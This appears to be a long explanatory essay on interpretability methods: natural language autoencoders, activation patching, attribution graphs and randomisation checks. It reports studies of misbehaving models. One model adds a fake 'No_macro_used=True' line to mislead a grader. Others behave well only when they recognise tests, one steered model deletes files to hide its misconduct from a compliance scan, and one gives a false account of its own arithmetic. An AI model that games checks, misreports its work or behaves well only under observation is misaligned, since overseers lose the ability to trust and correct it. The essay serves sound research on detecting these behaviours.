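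Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Potts regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

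Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent and Cammarata's of 90 percent don't necessarily contradict each other, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts work together. Correctly labelling every transistor in the chip Jonas and Kording studied, for example, would not have explained how it ran Donkey Kong.

Even if a model's neurons are legible, superposition can still occur elsewhere in the model. Each neuron adds its contribution to a list of numbers that passes through the layers. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all adding to a list of a few thousand numbers. Their contributions can't all be at right angles to each other, so methods that read this list, as most probes, SAEs and NLAs do, would still have to disentangle them.

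If the model's neurons were legible, the investigator could see that neurons for low-income areas were strongly active while the model processed the rejected applicant's form, without training an SAE first. She could also switch those neurons off directly, without relying on a second network to describe the model correctly. But many other neurons would also be active, for debts, dates and the layout of the form, and the labels wouldn't show which neurons changed the verdict. Single neurons also aren't the best detectors when there are labelled examples to train a classifier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons recognised harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

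### How natural language autoencoders work

Probes give a number, and SAEs and neurons give a list of labels. An NLA gives a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

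1. The **verbalizer** receives one activation in the place where the model would normally receive a word, together with a fixed instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
2. The **reconstructor** receives only this text and tries to rebuild the original activation from it.

If *h* is the activation and *z* is the text, the loss is the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both parts to reduce this squared distance. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those from which the reconstructor came closest to the original activation. Nobody knows what the activation means, but the training doesn't require that knowledge.

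At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the NLA a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a model would be paying attention to at the end of each of many text snippets, then trained both parts of the NLA on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations. The NLA's descriptions of activations are therefore initially based on another model's guesses. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

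The score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose four activations are the single numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and their average squared distance from it is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5. If the reconstructor returns 3, 5, 6 and 6, its average squared error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the FVE is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. This does not mean that 70 percent of the text is true. A reconstructor that always returned 5 would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

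Most of the information in the verbalizer's text seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could in principle have learned to encode information in the order of the passages or the choice of synonyms, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse.

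### A rhyme, a wrong language and a broken tool

In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", normally with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break, where the model had not yet written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

The researchers then tested whether the plan affected the output. They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the time the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing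 the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because much of the plan lies in other layers or at other tokens.

In a more practical case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause. The NLA's texts referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, the texts mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

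The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected that its training had rewarded guessing that language. They searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The NLA had not identified the cause, but it had helped them work out what kind of cause to look for. They would have kept the vodka theory for longer if they had inspected only the answers.

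In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's texts, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing which features contributed to the answer, and the results supported it. References to deception appeared in the texts only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers don't think it had planned to deceive anyone.

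An example from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like concealment. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. The model never wrote why it added the line, but the NLA's texts described it as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

### Unstated evaluation awareness

Researchers can use NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16 percent, although the model never mentioned being tested. In real claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic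 to train on, it was under 1 percent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got such figures by picking 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generating an NLA text for each token, and having another model judge whether the text referred to a test. They flagged the whole transcript if even one text did. This rule could inflate the numbers. If the grader wrongly flagged just one text in 200, about 22 percent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The low rate in real conversations makes a general error of that size unlikely, but those conversations differ from coding tests in subject and format. Real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff are a closer comparison. The method flagged 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations, but with so few sessions the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

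Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether their measure changed as expected. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a pattern associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted that pattern. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

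This is good evidence that the texts track something that distinguishes tests from real use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. An internal state that represented only artificial wording or the typical layout of a benchmark would have responded to all three changes in the same way. Their alternative fits SWE-bench especially well, because one of the texts counted as aware merely described the activation as consistent with that benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format without treating the task any differently.

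The measure can also miss awareness. In the test where a model can blackmail an engineer called Kyle, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests. The 26 percent is not an estimate of how often the model believes it is being tested.

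### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

The NLA's training rewards texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild an activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. In one of their examples, the text contains two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second wouldn't change the score, and neither would replacing it with something false, as long as the new words didn't change the reconstruction.

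The same could happen with the loan application. Suppose the verbalizer writes "applicant from a poor district, which makes rejection likely". The words "poor district" might identify the activation well enough for a high score. The training might never have tested the claim that the district makes rejection likely, which is what the applicant's lawyer wants to know about.

Editing the text changed the rhyme, so one could reply that the words must have had something to do with what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "rabbit" identifies a state that influences the output. But researchers established this by steering the model and reading what it wrote, a separate test from the reconstruction score. A word that identified the same state but described it wrongly would have had an equally good reconstruction score.

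Experiments from mid-2026 support this criticism. Researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and altered the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. When every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, later training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies can't help distinguish activations. When Claude wrote deliberately false summaries, the finished NLA had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal warm start, but only 0.7 percent of its claims about the text were plausible. Even with the normal warm start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during training.

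Both kinds of text usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for a fairly good reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, so larger NLAs may be less sensitive to their warm start. The NLA for Opus 4.6 confabulates less. Its claims were correct 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for particular names and 24 percent for details. However, its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

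Another experiment, on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, found that about 90 percent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's texts were wrong. Yet swapping these details for others of the same kind damaged the reconstruction about three times as much as changing the topic and style did, because the false details carried information that the reconstructor had learned to use. Adding a reward for names and numbers that occurred in the original text raised their share from 12 to 42 percent without harming the reconstruction. Training can therefore remove some confabulation, but this reward covers only claims that a program can look up, which excludes a claim that the model rejected someone because of her district.

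### Corroborating what an NLA reports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. Their verbalizer is a complete language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. They found that deleting true claims from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. All these checks concerned claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the input itself. They had no such check for claims about what the model was doing with the input.

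They advise reading the texts for recurring themes, giving more weight to a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens, and confirming it with an independent method before relying on it. They followed this advice in their own case studies, checking claims against training data in one and a trace of the model's features in another.

The investigator at the bank could do the same. If the texts just before the verdict repeatedly refer to a poor neighbourhood, she could train a probe to confirm that the activations represent it. She could then test whether the verdict changes when she submits the form with a different district, and when she suppresses the pattern inside the model. The computation required limits how widely she can search. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every token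 of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An NLA also reads only one layer, and a model may contain information that the NLA can't put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

For a loan decision, she can independently test what the NLA suggests. Šekrst and Geld point out that such testing is much harder where NLAs are most needed, such as for detecting a hidden goal or an unstated suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an NLA on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, and it mainly helped an auditing program connect the model's odd behaviours with that goal. With a model in ordinary use, however, nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

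## Tracing a computation and testing it by intervention

Suppose the investigator's probe shows that the bank model's activations represent the applicant's poor district, and the NLA's texts also mention it. The model may still have rejected her because of her debts, without using the district.

To find out, the investigator changes the representation, leaves the application as it is, and checks whether the verdict changes. This is a different test from changing the district on the form, which could affect the verdict through anything the model infers from the district, such as the applicant's savings or her ethnic background. With access to the weights, the investigator can try to suppress one of these inferences and leave the others intact.

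### Removing, steering and patching

Ablation means removing a component, such as a neuron or a feature, to see what the model does without it. The simplest way is to set the component's activation to zero. But if a neuron's value normally stays between 4 and 6, zero isn't neutral, because the rest of the model has never received that value from it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average over many inputs. The neuron then has an ordinary value but carries no information about the current input.

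Steering adds a pattern to the model's activations or subtracts it from them. If *h* is the activation and *v* is the pattern, the new activation is *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength and a negative *α* suppresses the pattern. The pattern can be an SAE feature, or the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Lindsey used steering to inject the thought of "dust".

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It suits the loan case because the inserted values come from a real application, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a strength:

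1. She writes two applications that differ only in the district and have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one matches a position in the other.
2. She runs the model on the poor-district form and notes the probability of rejection.
3. She runs it on the richer-district form and saves the activations.
4. She runs the poor-district form again. At one layer and one token, she replaces the activation with the saved one and lets the model compute everything after that as usual.
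5. She compares the result with the two unaltered runs.
6. She repeats this for other layers and tokens, and on many pairs of forms.

Researchers usually measure the effect in logits, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit of "Reject" minus the logit of "Approve" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the investigator patches the last token of the district's name at layer 20 and gets these results:

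| Run | Probability of rejection | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Poor district | 70% | 0.85 |
| Richer district | 20% | −1.39 |
| Poor district, one activation patched | 40% | −0.41 |

effect = (0.85 − (−0.41)) ÷ (0.85 − (−1.39)) = 56 percent

Patching this one activation removes a little over half of the difference the district makes. The rest presumably passes through other tokens, or had already moved to other positions by layer 20. Logits are more useful than probabilities here because probabilities barely change when the model is nearly certain. An increase of 1 in the logit difference moves a probability from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 99 to 99.6 percent.

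The patched activation carries everything that differs between the two forms at that token, which may include a guess about savings, a guess about ethnicity, or both. To separate them, the investigator could find a pattern for each and suppress one at a time. If the effect disappears when she suppresses the savings pattern but survives when she suppresses the ethnicity pattern, the bank has a better defence than if the results were reversed. This test works only if the patterns don't overlap, because otherwise suppressing one partly suppresses the other.

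### How to build an attribution graph

Patching works best when the investigator already suspects something, since she can't test all the hundreds of millions of activations behind a single verdict. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method that helps her decide where to look. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt.

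Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a set of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons. Like an SAE, it has a long list of features and uses few at a time. But while an SAE only rebuilds activations, a transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input, so its features can take the neurons' place in the computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

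Replacing the model's neurons with these features gives the replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller test model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts, which included only those the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real neurons' output. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. An error term has no label and no inputs, so the explanation stops wherever one appears.

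With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up:

contribution of *s* to *t* = (strength of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes −0.7, the total input is 2.5. The investigator can see where all of it came from, apart from the error.

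A graph of a short prompt can have millions of such connections, so the researchers prune it. They ignore whether each contribution is positive or negative, and convert the contributions to each feature into shares that add up to 1. If "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40 percent of the input to the answer, the path through "Texas" gives "Dallas" 20 percent of the influence on the answer. If "Dallas" also supplies 5 percent directly, its total is 25 percent. Dropping the features with the least influence typically shrinks a graph tenfold, but the smaller graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

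Hundreds of features may still remain. Someone then reads the texts that activate each one and groups the features that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features might respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped together if the model is spelling out an acronym and only the word's first letter matters.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original.

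### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The output would be the same whether the model worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

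The graph contained the two steps. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" contributed to a group that makes the model name a capital. That group and the Texas features both contributed to features that make the model say "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seemed to be using a shortcut as well.

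Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before testing them. They suppressed each group in the original model by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

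These results fit the graph, but a strong disturbance might stop a model from saying "Austin" for many reasons. Swapping features is a more demanding test. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found that features for California took the role that the Texas features had played. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

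Random damage would be very unlikely to produce that particular city, so the swap is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step and that the answer depends on that step. Swaps to some places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the computation.

The model produced its original answer partly by reasoning through Texas and partly by recalling it through the shortcut. The experiment doesn't measure how much each path contributed.

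### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 from the right: 6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 and found no carrying. The model used separate routes at the same time:

- One route dealt only with the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" contributed to a feature for that particular combination, which contributed to "the sum ends in 5".
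- Another estimated the size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 contributed to "the sum is near 92".

A number that is near 92 and ends in 5 is probably 95. (There was also a route of intermediate precision.)

The features for combinations work like entries in a memorised table. The model needs them because it can't get from separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature had a separate input for each number and became active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total as the inputs for those two sums, so the feature would also become active for at least one of them, even though neither equals 5.

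To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the original model. The last-digit route stopped working, the estimate of the size remained, and the model confidently answered 98. Adding 9 to itself would give that final 8. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would have given 92. They warn against reading much into the exact digits. The interventions support the claim that the two routes are separate, but nobody could have used the graph to predict both wrong answers.

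Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the explanation was false. Nothing in the model's training required its explanations to match its method. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments reduced its errors.

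The schoolbook method and the parallel routes both give 95, so an investigator with only this question and answer could not have caught the mistake. She might have caught it by checking thousands of sums for errors that someone who carries digits wouldn't make, if the model made any.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model had not been asked for a sum. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it predicted the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This role would be hard to guess from the texts that activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that when they looked only at such texts, they at first mistook a 6-and-9 feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

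### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Researchers have used the same kind of intervention to study the more practical question of whether a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier models in Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour, but it also said more often that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out how the model would behave if it did not recognise the tests.

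The researchers chose 14 patterns that might support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two prompts, such as a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. The researchers suppressed one pattern at a time, at every token, while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave.

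| Model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a random feature suppressed (10 tried) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, an evaluation pattern suppressed (14 tried) | At most 8–9%; mostly 1–5% or 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered | About 11% |

More than 80 percent of the time, the unaltered model stated that it suspected a test. Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made such statements significantly rarer, while suppressing random features reduced them less. The random features serve as a control, because any large change to a model's internals might make it behave erratically. Changes of the same size in ten arbitrary directions produced no misaligned actions.

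In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan is about to expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused and promised to be open about what it had done, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the "testing" pattern, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that its original refusal depended partly on an unstated awareness of being tested. However, the altered model unusually wrote no deliberation before deleting the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

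There are other reasons for caution. The researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression by hand to get the largest effect that didn't make the output incoherent, and the 8–9 percent is the highest of 14 results. By the rule of thumb for clean records, 0 failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, so one or two failures after suppressing a pattern are weak evidence that the suppression had an effect. A pattern might also combine evaluation awareness with something like a concern for ethics, so suppressing it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out.

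The results also varied with the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that this didn't account for all of its improvement over earlier models. That seems fair, since even the most effective suppression left the model behaving no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

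Repeating the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 gave weaker evidence. In automated audits, Anthropic found that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misbehaviour, but suppressing random features also increased it, to a lesser degree. At least part of the effect must therefore have come from disturbing the model. Misbehaviour did not change in tests of sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and it rose slightly in a blackmail test. In tests of deception and flattery, suppressing some of the patterns made the model behave better.

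Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and then on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos report, suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to help people misuse it but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

Evaluation awareness may still matter when suppressing it has only a small effect on behaviour, because the suppression may have been incomplete. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that researchers trained to write a particular marker in tests. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation, the model almost stopped writing the marker. Steering its activations reduced the marker less, so steering revealed only part of the behaviour's dependence on recognising a test, even though the researchers had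 trained that dependence into the model.

### Limits of tracing and intervention

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt and the addition problem are among the successes, but even their graphs cover a small fraction of what the model computed. According to Anthropic, understanding one graph in 2025 took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

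Error terms can hide the computation that a graph is meant to show. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write malware when asked in a message with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder had been trained on too little text of that kind to imitate the model on it.

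Fixing the attention patterns causes a different gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that was active on the correct option. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened when the model selected which tokens to attend to. The bank's investigator could have the same problem. A graph might show that information about the district reached the verdict, but not why the model attended to the district.

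The method is also poorly suited to agents, because a graph explains one token and an agent working for hours may read and write tens of thousands. One response is to trace only selected tokens, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does with written reasoning. This helps if the investigator can tell where the decision was made. In Macar and colleagues' experiment with the professor's hint, the influence built up over many small steps, and no single token would have explained it.

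#### Backups and side routes

Removing components one at a time can miss causes, just as changing one detail of the application at a time can. Suppose two routes inside the bank's model each carry information about the district. Removing only the first lowers the probability of rejection from 70 to 69 percent, and removing only the second lowers it to 68 percent, but removing both lowers it to 25 percent. Some components do almost nothing until another one fails, and then take over its function.

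This problem is common. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. Removing components together could address it, but even among a thousand features there are about 500,000 pairs to test. Patching in the opposite direction can help. If the investigator copies one route's activations from the poor-district run into the richer-district run and the model now rejects the applicant, that route is enough by itself to cause the rejection, even if backups exist.

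An intervention can also make a minor influence look like the main one. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do well on a flawed scoring system that, among other things, rewarded chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for what the scoring system rewarded contributed only weakly, and most of the influence came from features about cooking in general. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the scoring-system features, the answer changed to "vegetables". A small influence can tip a close decision, so it would be misleading to call those features the reason for the answer, even though the model wouldn't have said "Chocolate" without them.

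#### States the model never normally enters

Many interventions change a model's output only when they are unnaturally strong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to give the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms. To change the answer, they had to make the synonym features several times as strong as they are when someone actually asks for a synonym. A model forced into such a state may respond in ways that have nothing to do with how it normally works.

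Very strong steering is easy to recognise because the output becomes empty or garbled, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports for several open models. Weaker steering can distort a model's behaviour without these signs, as the random features did in Claude Opus 4.5. Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The patched activation is ordinary for a richer district, but the rest of the form still gives the poor district, and the model may never have processed that combination.

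As precautions, the investigator can use the weakest push that changes the verdict, repeat the test with random patterns of the same size, and check that the model still handles unrelated applications normally. She should also give most weight to effects on the output. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers held part of the model fixed during an intervention, which guaranteed that some features inside that part would respond as the graph predicted. Those responses were therefore not evidence for the graph, but the output "Sacramento" was, because nothing guaranteed it.

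### Cheaper and wider tracing

For the first months, only Anthropic's researchers could use the method on the company's models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making graphs of models with public weights. Graphs then became easy to produce, and reading them was the slow part.

Language models can now do much of the work of interpreting an attribution graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a researcher needs one to two hours to label and group the features in one graph. They gave the job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which described each feature from five texts that activate it, sorted the descriptions into groups and then revised the groups. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585. In automated tests on 15 graphs that people had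 already annotated, the model's groups were rated as easy to interpret as the human ones, or slightly easier.

Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the program found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the right answer more likely. Two of the three failures were errors by the program, and in the third the pruned graph contained no features for the intermediate step.

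At these prices, a researcher can look for surprises without starting from a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which one person would have needed at least half a year to annotate. Another model, GPT-5.4, picked ten for people to inspect, and two proved interesting. One snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Its features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently been representing the river in advance, much as Claude did with its rhyme.

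All this work used Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, and questions whose structure researchers already knew. On arithmetic, the program's groups were too coarse to show the separate routes. The program also ignores information a human annotator would use, namely where in the text a feature is active and which features feed which. *ADAG* (2026) uses some of this information. It groups features by their contributions, then one language model proposes a label for each group and another scores the label.

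Arora and colleagues traced the model's own neurons instead of using a replacement model, so they didn't have to train a transcoder and had no error terms from an imperfect copy. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", and they measured this preference as the difference between the two logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with roughly 459,000 neurons, they estimated each neuron's contribution and kept only the neurons that contributed most. With about 200 neurons active and the others held at their averages, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. They also repeated the Dallas study and found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, which they could steer to change the answer.

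These 200 neurons are far fewer than the thousands per token that inneratom-ai found necessary. That test required the model to keep predicting all text nearly as well as before, while Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only one choice between two words. The bank's investigator also needs to explain a choice between two words, "Approve" and "Reject", and can use pairs of forms that differ only in the district, much as Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences. But her model has to take a whole application into account, while the choice in their sentences depended on whether a noun was singular or plural.

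To find neurons this way, a researcher has to choose the behaviour first. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) instead searches a model for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. Some of the behaviours it finds are at the level of individual tokens and are much simpler than a loan decision.

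## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose the investigator concludes that the bank's model rejected the applicant because the name of her district activated a pattern for poor neighbourhoods, which raised the probability of rejection. A probe found the pattern, and suppressing it changed the model's decision. The bank's lawyers will ask whether the same methods could have produced an equally convincing story about something else.

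An explanation from any method, including the model's own account, should pass five tests:

1. It could have failed. Before the experiment, the investigator writes down a result that would refute the explanation, for example that the probability of rejection stays near 70 percent when she suppresses the pattern. "The model weighed her whole profile" rules out no result, so no experiment can support it.
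2. It beats a simple baseline. If the model rejects 80 percent of applicants, someone who always guesses "Reject" is right 80 percent of the time. An explanation that predicts 81 percent of verdicts adds almost nothing.
3. It predicts new cases. She tries it on applications that played no part in finding it, much as Mayne and colleagues did with models' explanations of themselves.
4. It survives a change of method. If steering points to the district but changing the district on the form makes no difference, at least one experiment has misled her. The result also shouldn't depend on arbitrary settings.
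5. It disappears when it should. She repeats the analysis where the explanation can't be true, for instance on a copy of the model with random weights. If the analysis still finds a pattern for poor neighbourhoods, finding one in the real model means much less.

### Scrambled models

Researchers carry out the last of these tests with randomisation controls, in which they destroy whatever a method is supposed to find and then run the method anyway. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the weights of trained image-recognition models with random ones, working from the last layer back to the first. A scrambled model can no longer recognise anything, so its saliency maps should look very different from those of the trained model.

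Some maps did change, including those based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. But two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the model was randomized. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

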